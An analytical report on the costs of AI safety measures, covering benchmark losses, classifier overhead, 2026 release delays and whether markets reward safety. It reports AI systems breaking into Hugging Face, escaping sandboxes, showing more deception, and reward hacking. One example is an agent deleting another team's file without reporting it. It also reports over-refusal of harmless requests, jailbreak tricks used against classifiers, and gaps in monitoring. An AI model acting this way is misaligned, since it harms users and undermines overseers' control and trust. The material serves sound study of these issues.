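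They did find the likely cause of another loss. As the alignment strength rose from 0 to 2, Qwen's score on the second turn of a conversation fell from 7.01 to 5.58 out of 10. The ranked answers came only from single exchanges, so the model had learned to treat each request separately. For example, it solved a puzzle about the colours of five parked cars, but when the user asked for the colours in reverse order, it listed popular car colours. After an additional round of training on longer dialogues before the alignment step, the second-turn score was 7.06 even at strength 2. The developers could therefore fill this gap in the data without giving up the alignment.

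The rankings rewarded helpfulness as well as safety, so the experiment doesn't measure the cost of safety alone. At normal strength, Qwen's win rate on Arena-Hard, a test that estimates which answers people would prefer, rose from 8.3% to 45.1%. Most users would probably choose the aligned Qwen despite its weaker arithmetic.

### Unequal costs across languages

Most of these tests are in English, and an English average can hide effects on people who use other languages. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared the performance loss from safety training in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, using four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. They made an unaligned counterpart of each model by removing the direction in its internal activity that controls refusal. This approximates the helpful-only baseline that most studies lack.

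They gave both versions harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer, and asked another model, GPT-5-mini, which answer was more helpful. The safety cost for a language L is the probability that the judge prefers the unaligned answer:

$$\text{Cost}_L = P(\text{unaligned answer preferred} \mid L)$$

Cost_L is hard to interpret on its own because even two equally good models would each win some comparisons. The useful figure is the difference from English, Cost_L − Cost_English.

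That difference was positive in most cases. In many languages, alignment reduced helpfulness more than in English and reduced harmful answers less. In Chinese, alignment improved safety almost as much as in English, but in most of the models it reduced helpfulness more. The loss of helpfulness looked small for Qwen3-32B in some languages only because its safety training had little effect in them. Results were more even across languages for Llama 3.3 than for Qwen2.5 or Gemma 3, although the developers of those two models emphasise multilingual support.

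Refusals explain only part of the drop in performance. They account for most of it on the hardest set of questions, but on the other two sets the aligned and unaligned versions refused almost equally often, and the judge still preferred the unaligned version's answers. Yoon and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 why one answer was better when both versions had answered. The most common reasons were that the better answer gave more usable information or covered more of the subject. An aligned model can therefore appear to comply while giving less help, which neither an exam score nor a count of refusals would show. However, the comparison relies on the judgement of language models, and removing a refusal direction from a model only approximates one that never had safety training.

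### A geometric model of the tradeoff

Young offers a mathematical account of why the cost varies. Inside a language model, a piece of text becomes a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Young assumes that safety corresponds to one direction in this space and a particular capability to another. Training moves the point. The move has a maximum length B, because developers penalise training that takes a model too far from its starting point. The safety gain S is the distance the point moves in the safety direction, and the capability change C is the distance it moves in the capability direction. If a is the angle between the two directions, the largest possible safety gain for a given C is

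$$S = C\cos a + \sin a\,\sqrt{B^2 - C^2}$$

The formula follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The move has a part of length C along the capability direction and a part of length at most √(B² − C²) at right angles to it. A unit step in the safety direction has parts cos a along the capability direction and sin a at right angles to it. Multiplying the matching parts and adding the products gives S.

Suppose B = 1 and a = 120°, so that the safety and capability directions partly oppose each other. A developer who wants as much safety as possible moves straight along the safety direction. Then S = 1 and C = cos 120° = −0.5, so full safety lowers capability by half a unit. A developer who refuses to lose any capability sets C = 0 and still gets S = sin 120°, or about 0.87. The whole capability loss therefore comes from the last 13% of the safety, and the loss per unit of safety grows towards the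 end. Raising safety from 0.87 to 0.91 lowers capability by 0.1, and raising it by the remaining 0.09 lowers capability by another 0.4.

Other angles give very different results:

| Angle | Capability change at full safety | Safety gain with capability fixed | Young's "tax rate" (cos² a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | +1.00 | 0 | 1 |
| 60° | +0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 120° | −0.50 | 0.87 | 0.25 |
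| 180° | −1.00 | 0 | 1 |

Young's description of the angle contradicts the formula. The paper describes an angle near 0° as the hard case, in which any gain in safety brings an almost equal loss of capability. But at 0° the formula reduces to S = C, so safety and capability rise together. The one-for-one loss occurs at 180°, where S = −C. Young's "tax rate" has a related problem, because squaring the cosine removes its sign. The rate is 0.25 at 60°, where full safety adds half a unit of capability, and also 0.25 at 120°, where it removes half a unit. The rate measures how closely safety and a capability are linked, but a developer also needs the sign of the cosine to know whether safety raises or lowers that capability.

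With that correction, the model can represent both sides of the argument about the enabler frame. AE Studio's favourable examples correspond to angles below 90°, and its critics' examples to angles above 90°. Each capability has its own angle, so a single model can have both.

Young also predicts that some of the overlap between safety and capabilities should shrink as models grow, because small models have to fit many unrelated features into a space with few dimensions. The rest of the overlap comes from the tasks themselves, and larger models won't fully remove it. For example, persuasive writing and manipulation both require working out what readers believe and which emotions will move them. Young proposes testing this by plotting the tax for each task against model size. The tax would be an engineering problem if it shrinks as models grow, and a lasting tradeoff if it levels off.

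The paper has no experiments, and the available results give its prediction mixed support. Training on Huang's examples lowered the MATH-500 score of s1.1-7B by 71 points and that of the 32-billion-parameter version by only 18. On GPQA, however, the larger model's score fell more, by 25 points compared with 14. Sun and colleagues trained Qwen models of three sizes on safety examples and tested how well they followed instructions. Scores fell by 5 points at 0.5 billion parameters, 3 at 3 billion and 7 at 7 billion, with no steady trend.

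The formula also applies only to small changes. Llama gained 3.6 points in mathematics at strength 1. If it had kept moving in the same direction, that gain should have roughly doubled at strength 2, but it became a loss of 2.3 points. Young acknowledges this limit and adds that the theory covers average behaviour, so it doesn't describe resistance to deliberate attacks. The theory also takes the safety direction as given, although finding the right one may be the harder problem.

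### Removing the harmful part of each update

Setting C = 0 in Young's example does roughly what orthogonal gradient projection does. Sun and colleagues use this method to remove the part of each safety training step that would disturb other skills. They protected one direction for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, and in some of their tests 100 to 200 examples per direction were enough.

They also tested the older remedies, so the methods can be compared directly. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B after two stages of safety training, first imitating good answers and then learning from pairs of better and worse ones. "General data" means mixing in ordinary helpful answers, which is similar to OpenAI's remedy for InstructGPT. The first safety test uses plainly harmful requests, and the second uses harmful requests from real conversations.

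| Llama 3.1 8B, score (%) | Following instructions | Safety, harmful requests | Safety, real conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 67.28 | 56.59 | 15.80 |
| Safety training alone | 43.25 | 99.87 | 59.40 |
| With model averaging | 62.11 | 83.29 | 36.00 |
| With general data | 59.15 | 75.73 | 17.60 |
| With projection | 57.67 | 94.48 | 45.80 |

Every remedy recovers some of the lost skill and gives up some safety. General data restored most of the model's ability to follow instructions but left it hardly safer than before in real conversations. Projection kept much more of the safety, but the model still lost almost 10 points in following instructions, because projection protects only the directions the researchers chose to measure, and only approximately.

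The same method nearly removed Qwen2.5-7B's loss in instruction following, leaving its score at 63.96 compared with 64.33 before safety training. But the model's MMLU score was 70.64, lower than the 72.14 it reached with no remedy. The method therefore changes which abilities decline as well as how much they decline. Projection also raised the time for the first stage of training from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while mixing in general data took more than 4 hours.

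*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more permissive projection for reasoning models. At each step, it compares the safety update with an update that would improve reasoning. If the two conflict, it removes only the conflicting part of the safety update. Otherwise, it leaves the safety update unchanged. In Young's terms, capability may rise but not fall, at least to a first approximation.

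The researchers combine this with what they call verifiable rewards. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines a verifiable reward as one that comes from a simple, deterministic function instead of a large model, such as a program that checks the final number in a mathematics problem. SAVeR² has such rewards for mathematics and code, but its safety rewards don't meet the definition because GPT-4o grades each response. The grade depends on whether the reasoning considers the safety of the request, whether anything in the response is harmful, whether the reasoning and the answer agree, and whether the answer is useful. The grades can therefore contain GPT-4o's mistakes.

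The researchers write that their projection effectively eliminates the safety tax. The average safety score of a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters rose from 44.03 to 92.80, while its average on five general tests fell only slightly, from 65.50 to 64.82. The general average rose slightly for the 1.5-billion and 14-billion versions. The researchers also trained the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell from 86.63 to 85.29.

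That conclusion is too strong, even for the 7-billion-parameter model. Its score on a coding test fell from 39.76 to 33.73, a drop that its average doesn't show. The models also practised mathematics and code during the safety training, which may have masked some of the damage. A fairer baseline would be a model given the same practice without the safety training.

The larger problem is refusals. After the training, the 7-billion-parameter model kept its examination results, but it refused 47.67% of harmless requests that look suspicious, up from 4.67%. Training on additional harmless examples reduced this to 22.33%, still almost five times the original rate. The safety scores of the two versions show that the reported average of 64.82 belongs to the one that refused almost half of these requests.

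### Alignment data in pretraining

Another approach starts during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Pretraining data contain many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive or seize power, and a model may learn from them how an AI is supposed to behave. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, varying the text about AI and keeping the rest mostly the same. In one version, about 1% of the text consisted of artificial documents in which AI systems faced a tempting misaligned choice and behaved well.

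The researchers then gave each model short scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the AI designs its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the additional documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from textbooks that the researchers had not used to write the documents, the rates were 40% and 6%. Removing most discussion of AI from the data worked less well than adding good examples, and the model trained that way chose the misaligned action 31% of the time on the first set of questions. The benefit of the added documents lasted through later training as an assistant. When the researchers told both models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary one chose misaligned actions 34% of the time and the other 9%.

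The average score on seven capability tests fell slightly, from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. Tice and colleagues call this a minimal safety tax. Some individual tests showed larger drops. The model that saw the documents throughout fell from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning, and the two later versions lost 6 points on MMLU. Each kind of model took about 20,000 hours of computing on advanced chips, so the researchers trained only one of each and can't tell how much of the difference is due to chance.

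This experiment comes closer than the others to testing the alignment people worry about in advanced AI, because it concerns what a system would choose and not only which requests it refuses. The test is still far from real behaviour, since choosing the honest option on a two-option question is easy compared with staying honest during a long task. Tice and colleagues say their models are too weak for more realistic tests.

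### What these experiments leave out

Nearly all of these results come from open models that are small compared with the leading commercial systems. Most have fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the researchers usually added safety training to a finished model. A company that plans helpfulness and safety together, with more varied data and far more testing, may lose less performance. It may also have losses that these tests don't measure, such as the useful detail missing from Yoon's aligned answers.

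The usual measure of safety is also weak. If the score is the share of harmful requests a model refuses, a model that refuses everything gets full marks. Xie and colleagues found that training on just ten of Huang's examples raised their model's rate of safe responses from 38.3% to 89.3%, but the model then answered only about half of a set of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. Such training teaches a habit of refusing, and its results don't show how much stopping a capable agent from deceiving its developers or hiding its mistakes would reduce its performance.

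Outside researchers can't easily fill these gaps for frontier models. They would need scores for a model and its helpful-only version on the same tests, and few such comparisons are public. A large performance loss in a small Qwen model or a gain in a small Llama model doesn't reliably show how safety training affects the performance of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google models.

### Which of the four claims the results support

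The experiments support the overlap claim. Llama improved at mathematics and truthfulness after the same preference training, and Anthropic's large models did better on some tests after RLHF. These gains came from training that also rewarded helpfulness, so they don't show that teaching a model to refuse makes it more capable. The best evidence on refusal training alone comes from Xie's small-parameter variant, in which safety rose sharply and reasoning did not get worse.

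These results mostly contradict the claim that safety training involves no tradeoff. Better methods reduced the loss, in some cases to a point or two on the average test, but each of the main ones still caused some loss in mathematics, coding, instruction following, help with harmless requests or safety itself. An advocate can truthfully say that good methods cause much smaller losses than crude ones, but can claim there is no loss only by leaving out most of these results.

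The experiments show that a developer can recover lost performance by improving the safety training or by doing less of it, and the second takes less work. They don't test the market claim. They also don't test the precondition claim, because a benchmark can't show whether society will go on using unsafe AI.

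## What safeguards cost in computing, time and revenue

Safeguards can make a model more expensive to run, delay its release by months or lose its developer a contract, all without lowering its benchmark scores. Benchmarks don't measure these effects because they test only a finished model's answers. Many safeguards are separate programs that run alongside the model, or decisions about when to release it and whom to sell it to.

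How much a safeguard's cost weakens the claim that safety serves capabilities depends on what the developer gets in return. Some spending fixes a defective product, and a company that cared only about its customers would pay for it too. Some is an investment that the company later recovers. The rest is strictly a tax, because the company never gets the money or time back, even if the public is safer. A single decision can involve all three kinds of spending.

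### Classifiers that screen conversations

Anthropic has published detailed figures on the running costs of its constitutional classifiers. These are AI models that check conversations with Claude, the company's main model, and block those that would help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a written list of what is allowed, such as recipes for mustard, and what isn't, such as recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write large numbers of artificial conversations, some in the style of known jailbreaks, and the classifiers learn from these. In the first system, one classifier read the user's request and another read Claude's answer.

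Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a prototype that 183 people attacked for more than 3,000 hours. None found a single method that made Claude answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless questions and used too much computing to be practical. An improved version reduced the success rate of 10,000 artificial jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It needed 23.7% more computing than Claude alone. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the sample of 5,000 conversations, which could have been due to chance.

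Anthropic said at the time that this protection came with "only minimal additional cost". About a year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the same overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The company had published the figures from the start, so readers could judge them, but its researchers described the overhead and refusals as an obstacle only when they had a more efficient replacement to present.

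Attackers had beaten the first system by scattering a forbidden question through a piece of computer code, or by having Claude call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings". Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced its pair of classifiers with one that reads each answer together with the request. This more than halved the rate of serious breaches but needed 50% more computing. They then added a classifier that uses less computing to screen all traffic and pass only about a tenth of it to the more demanding one. Together with newer models and better engineering, this reduced the computing needed by a factor of 5.4. Finally, they replaced the screening classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude already computes while it writes.

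| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7% | About 1% |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 points more | 0.05% |
| Serious breaches per million attack queries | 18.7 | 5.1 |

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the figures for the later version's extra computing and refusals. The extra computing fell to roughly one twenty-fourth of its first level. Cunningham and colleagues report a more than 40-fold reduction, but they compare the final system with an intermediate design that needed much more computing. Anthropic also measured the first percentage against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second against Claude Opus 4, a larger model. The same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that needs more computing, so the change of model may account for part of the fall.

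Even so, this is good evidence for AE Studio's comparison with solar power, because research made a safeguard both much cheaper and more effective. The classifiers still add about 1% to the cost of running Claude, though. That figure excludes the cost of the research, which Anthropic recovers through savings whenever it would otherwise have run the more expensive version.

The refusal rate is an average over all kinds of conversation, so it can hide a much higher rate for a few users. A rate of 0.05% is one conversation in 2,000. If one conversation in 1,000 concerned biological research and all the refusals occurred in those, half of the biologists' conversations would end in a refusal. *BioFirewall* (2026), which tested whether Claude models could screen biological sequences for hazards, shows how uneven refusals can be. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 37.6% of the harmless sequences,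 Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused almost none. Sonnet refused only slightly more of the toxins than Opus did (83% compared with 76%), so most of its wrongful refusals added little caution. Haiku refused no toxins. The refusals may have come from the models' own training instead of the classifiers.

The running costs of OpenAI's safeguards are less clear. The company monitors its Astra model for misaligned behaviour whenever customers let it use tools, and, according to *Exstill* (2026), it acknowledges that this takes significant computing power. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that safety monitoring during development requires 20% extra computing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass this cost directly to customers, so it would have to come out of profits or other work.

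Developers can save money by monitoring less closely, but they lose some protection. *Exstill* points out that in a two-stage system, a dangerous exchange that the cheap first screen misses never reaches the strong classifier. OpenAI sometimes runs its more careful checks in parallel with the model so that users don't have to wait. If the model can send emails or delete files, such a check may finish only after the damage is done.

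### Keeping the reasoning readable

Developers monitor the written reasoning of models for signs of deception or forbidden plans. This works only if the model needs to write down the important steps and does so honestly. A more powerful model may solve the same problem without writing much down, so a developer who wants to read the reasoning may have to use a weaker model and let it reason for longer.

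To use invented numbers, suppose a large model needs 1,000 words of reasoning to solve a problem, and a smaller one needs 5,000 words but costs a third as much per word. The smaller model's solution then costs about 67% more, and the customer probably waits longer for it. If the smaller model can't solve the problem however long it reasons, the developer has to give up either that ability or readable reasoning.

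This tax may be growing. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in December 2026 that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and that no other method of oversight can yet fully replace reading that reasoning. An OpenAI study from November 2026 found that models' ability to reason without writing it down closely follows improvements in pretraining, so progress that makes models better can also make them harder to monitor. Readable reasoning has some value for customers, such as programmers tracing a mistake, but they have less reason to pay for it when the answers are already good.

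### Delays in 2026

Several developers held back models or paused training during 2026.

| Dates | What the company held back | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | General release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models | Cyber safeguards were not ready |
| April to September | Release of Meta's Muse agent | Safety and security concerns |
| August | Two weeks of some OpenAI training, and its largest planned run for longer | A hacking incident and Astra's possible cyber capabilities |
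| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| From 28 September | GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | It fell short in alignment tests |

OpenAI's August pause followed an incident in July, when models it was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Constantin's *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities, and that it paused some work on the model. OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, which Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* describes as a halt to reinforcement learning (training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards) on the models closest to release.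 Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a pause in testing and adds that OpenAI didn't answer questions about when the slowdown began.

The August pause was mainly for repairs. A company whose test systems break into other businesses has to fix them, whatever it thinks about the long-term risks of AI. The caution about Astra's hacking ability is harder to classify. Finding security flaws is useful to customers who want to fix them, so the ability isn't a defect. Because the danger is mostly to other people, holding the model back is closer to a cost the company bears to protect them.

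The September pause let OpenAI fix existing problems and build stronger barriers that it can reuse in later training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes moving this work into offline environments and telling the company's strongest models to attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape from hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. Some costs will recur. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that frontier training now runs without live internet access. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* had also argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

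Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* offers a way to measure such delays by comparing how fast a developer progresses towards its goals with how fast it would progress if it ignored the danger from its own systems. OpenAI's two pauses lasted about 25 days in total, which would be a 7% slowdown for the year if all its work had stopped. Smaller training runs continued in August, so 7% is too high for the company as a whole, but its largest planned run was on hold for longer than the two weeks. The estimate also leaves out computing and staff time spent on monitoring when nothing is paused.

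OpenAI announced on 28 September that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that ability against unauthorised behaviour. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model also showed more deception. An agent that keeps trying is more useful, but it may also be more likely to get around obstacles that someone put there on purpose.

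If customers would have rejected GPT-6.1 for exceeding its instructions, OpenAI was fixing a bad product, but if they would have bought it and other people would have suffered the consequences, its losses were a cost of safety. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap in its sales probably lasted about a month. It also lost at least part of what it had spent on GPT-6.1, though any work it reused in GPT-6.2 was an investment.

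OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing releases. This is direct evidence against the claim that safety and capabilities involve no tradeoff, and it comes from a company that in 2023 called discussing them separately a false dichotomy. Jensen Huang, who called the choice between speed and safety a false one, accepts some delay. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported him as saying that companies should pause to fix a product they notice is unsafe, and otherwise "run as fast as they can".

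Meta's delay of Muse, an AI agent for consumers, looks most like a repair. Mark Zuckerberg, who used the delay to argue that companies already police themselves, called it "clearly the right thing for people and for us". People won't trust an insecure agent with their accounts or shopping, so Meta had a commercial reason to wait. According to Reuters, employees were still reporting failures in the week of the launch. It's hard to tell how much of the five-month delay was due to safety, because companies often postpone products that don't work well yet, and the same fault can make an agent both unreliable and unsafe.

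### The revenue Anthropic says it gave up

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company has at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He links to his 21 October post answering Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had criticised Anthropic over a draft AI safety bill. The post lists nine choices from the previous year that he calls commercially costly and good for safety.

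The delayed release of Anthropic's Mythos models is the clearest example. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic first had the models in February but gave them only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June. Amodei thinks the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Other developers kept working in the meantime, and by October Anthropic said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. The delay could therefore protect the public only for a limited time, though defenders could use that time to fix the flaws that Mythos found.

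Amodei also says that biologists joke about Anthropic's strict safeguards against biological weapons, and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Claude. If customers leave because of the safeguards, the lost revenue won't show up in Claude's exam scores or in the 1% of extra computing.

Anthropic gave up a $200 million Pentagon contract over safeguards, according to Huxiu's *从离开OpenAI，到拒绝五角大楼，Anthropic的四个侧面* (2026), a Chinese profile of the company. Anthropic wanted a written promise that the military would not use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon refused. Huxiu puts the company's annualised revenue at $9 billion at the end of 2025 and at more than $60 billion later, so the contract was worth about 2% of a year's revenue at the earlier rate and 0.3% at the later one. But the Pentagon also threatened to list Anthropic as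 a supply-chain risk, which could have cost it far more business than the contract.

The remaining choices include supporting a California AI safety law, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and giving stock to a public benefit fund. Many of the nine choices reflect political or ethical commitments and don't make Claude itself behave more safely. They show that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for its principles, but they are little evidence of what it costs to make a model safe.

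Some of the sacrifices may also bring benefits that make up for the losses. Amodei writes that many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices, and that he sometimes sees a similar effect among customers. A decision that attracts good engineers is partly an investment. Amodei acknowledges that people could suggest ulterior motives for each of his examples. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, accepts that the choices had substantial costs and sees no sinister schemes behind them, but he thinks other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. If so, the losses in those cases were real but are weaker evidence of how much the company will give up for safety.

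How much a developer sacrifices for a safeguard doesn't show how much the safeguard reduces risk. Redwood Research observes that a developer under pressure from its staff, the public or a government will tend to choose the measure that satisfies them with the least sacrifice. That measure may not be the one that reduces risk most, so a company could give up a lot for a safeguard that achieves little.

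### Whether an unsafe release would have cost more

Defenders of these decisions reply that releasing an unsafe system would have been more expensive. Let p be the chance of a serious incident if the company releases a model now, and q the chance if it first spends time on safeguards. If an incident would cost the company L and the delay costs it C, the delay saves money on average when

$$(p - q)\,L > C$$

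Suppose delaying a release costs a company $100 million and reduces the chance of an incident from 5% to 1%. If an incident would cost the company $3 billion, the delay saves it $120 million on average, more than the delay costs. If an incident would cost it only $1 billion, the delay saves $40 million on average, so the company loses $60 million by waiting. If that $1 billion incident would also do $4 billion of damage to other people, the delay prevents $200 million of harm on average, twice what it costs, but the company still loses $60 million. Whether an unsafe release would have "cost more" than the delay can therefore depend on whose costs the speaker counts.

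OpenAI's experience gives the defenders some support. The break-in at Hugging Face contributed to a two-week pause and to the delay of OpenAI's largest planned run, so weak containment slowed the company's work as well as embarrassing it. To show that stronger containment would have saved resources overall, OpenAI would also have to estimate what building it earlier would have required and how likely it was to prevent the break-in.

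For the other cases, the most useful evidence would be the estimates companies made before they decided, including the sales they expected to lose and how likely they thought an incident was. OpenAI could also run GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tasks and publish how often each exceeded its instructions. Outsiders could compare many releases by cautious and hasty developers and count customers lost, legal claims and emergency repairs. A single successful launch proves little, because if an unsafe release has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident, 19 out of 20 such releases will, on average, appear safe.

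## Whether customers pay for safety

People who think the market will reward safety accept that safeguards cost money, but they expect customers to cover enough of the cost that nobody has to force companies to be careful. Mark Zuckerberg argued this in a post on 15 September 2026 that rejected calls for the industry to slow down. As Quiroz-Gutierrez reported, he said AI laboratories have a strong incentive to align their models because "people won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them."

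According to *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (Kitson, 2026), Zuckerberg also wrote that trust and reliability are "quickly becoming the most important capabilities" of a good AI product, and that any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. He argued that the threat of lawsuits makes companies act responsibly, and gave Meta's delay of its Muse agent as an example.

The argument has four steps:

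1. Buyers want AI systems that do what they ask.
2. Buyers can tell which systems do.
3. Developers therefore make more money if they align their models.
4. Competition therefore supplies the alignment that society needs.

The spread of RLHF is the best evidence that customers pay for safety, because developers adopted it to please customers and no law required it. But customers notice its effects within minutes, so its success is weak evidence that they would pay for safety work they can't see.

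The meaning of "alignment" also changes partway through the argument. Zuckerberg was writing about alignment with users, but society also needs alignment with the public. Even if buyers get exactly what they want, that protects the public only where its interests match the buyers' interests.

### What business buyers want

Businesses that use AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as web browsers, care about reliability. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had a system in use or in a pilot. Core technical performance, which includes reliability, was the top priority for 38% of practitioners, while 17% put compliance first and 3% governance.

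These teams also give up capability to get reliability. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes. One team's agent can diagnose faults in a company's live systems and write reports for engineers, but can't change anything. *Making Sense of AI Agents Hype* (2026) describes a similar pattern, in which errors and delays reduced users' confidence, so teams began with simple tasks and gave their agents more freedom only after testing.

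These restrictions support Zuckerberg's case, because a developer whose agent could safely work unattended for a hundred steps would have a valuable product. They also weaken it, because businesses that provide much of their own safety through human checks and limited access will pay the developer less for a safer model. These businesses also mostly want correct work. The teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed put quality ahead of security, although 69% of the surveyed agents retrieve confidential data. The researchers found many participants through their own professional networks, and they concentrated on systems in use, so they missed companies that had tried an agent and given up.

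Official surveys suggest that businesses without AI have other worries. In 2025, Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, asked companies why they didn't use it. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, published by Bulgaria's chamber of commerce (BCCI), gives the answers of companies with at least ten staff that had considered AI. About 70% lacked the expertise, 54% were unsure of the legal consequences, and 53% worried about breaching data protection or privacy. Only 18% thought AI would not be useful.

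*Why European businesses are not using AI tools* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports the Eurostat data as shares of all companies of a given size, so the figures are much smaller. Among companies with 50 to 249 staff, 10.5% cited a lack of expertise and 3.5% cited ethical considerations. The listed reasons don't include unreliable answers, so these data don't measure how many companies avoid AI because of them.

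In the United States, 18% of firms used AI in a business function in the winter of 2025–26, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper. When the bureau asked firms with no plans to adopt AI why not, the most common answer in North Carolina was that AI was "not applicable" to the business, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. The second most common was that the firm didn't know enough about what AI can do.

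Reliability came first in only one of these general business surveys. In YouGov's *Will AI replace traditional software tools for small businesses in the UK*, 65% of small businesses that use software named reliability and accuracy as a top barrier to adopting AI, and about half named data security and privacy.

The surveys covered different groups and questions, but together they suggest that many companies without AI lack the skills or see no use for it, while companies that build with it struggle with its errors. So there is a market for reliability, though distrust is only one of several obstacles to adoption. The legal doubts complicate the market claim, because competition between developers won't settle who is liable when an AI makes a mistake; companies need legislators and courts to do that.

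### Whether buyers can tell which systems are safe

Many buyers have no systematic way to check what an agent does. Three-quarters of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had no benchmark for their agent and relied on experts' opinions, users' feedback and comparisons between versions. Programmers have an unusual advantage because they can run the code and see whether it works. A team whose agent handles insurance approvals may learn of a mistake only when the company loses money or a patient's treatment is late.

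Reward hacking is especially hard to notice. An agent does this when it satisfies the measure of its success without doing the job properly, for example by tampering with the program that grades its work. On 1 December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the safety tests it runs. The tracker includes the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheats this way across 25 scenarios.

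| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion. Whoever set the task would have seen only that there was now enough space.

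If buyers could see cheating and refused to pay for it, models that differ this much would be unlikely to stay on sale together. But they may also stay on sale because some customers use the worst models only for tasks that offer little chance to cheat, or accept the risk for a lower price. The estimates are rough, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, but the gap between the best and worst models is much larger than that uncertainty.

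Part of the ranking supports Zuckerberg's view. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the industry's leaders, made all seven of the models that cheated least, which is what we would expect if laboratories that neglect alignment fall behind. But customers can't have caused this by comparing Gray Swan's scores, which had only just appeared. The next year will be a better test, because if buyers respond to such information, the models that cheat most should improve or lose customers.

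The developer's name is a poor guide, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%. A buyer also can't rely on a single test. Gray Swan also measures prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or document that an agent will read, and Google's newest models did best on that test. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, says that 15 attempts compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3%.

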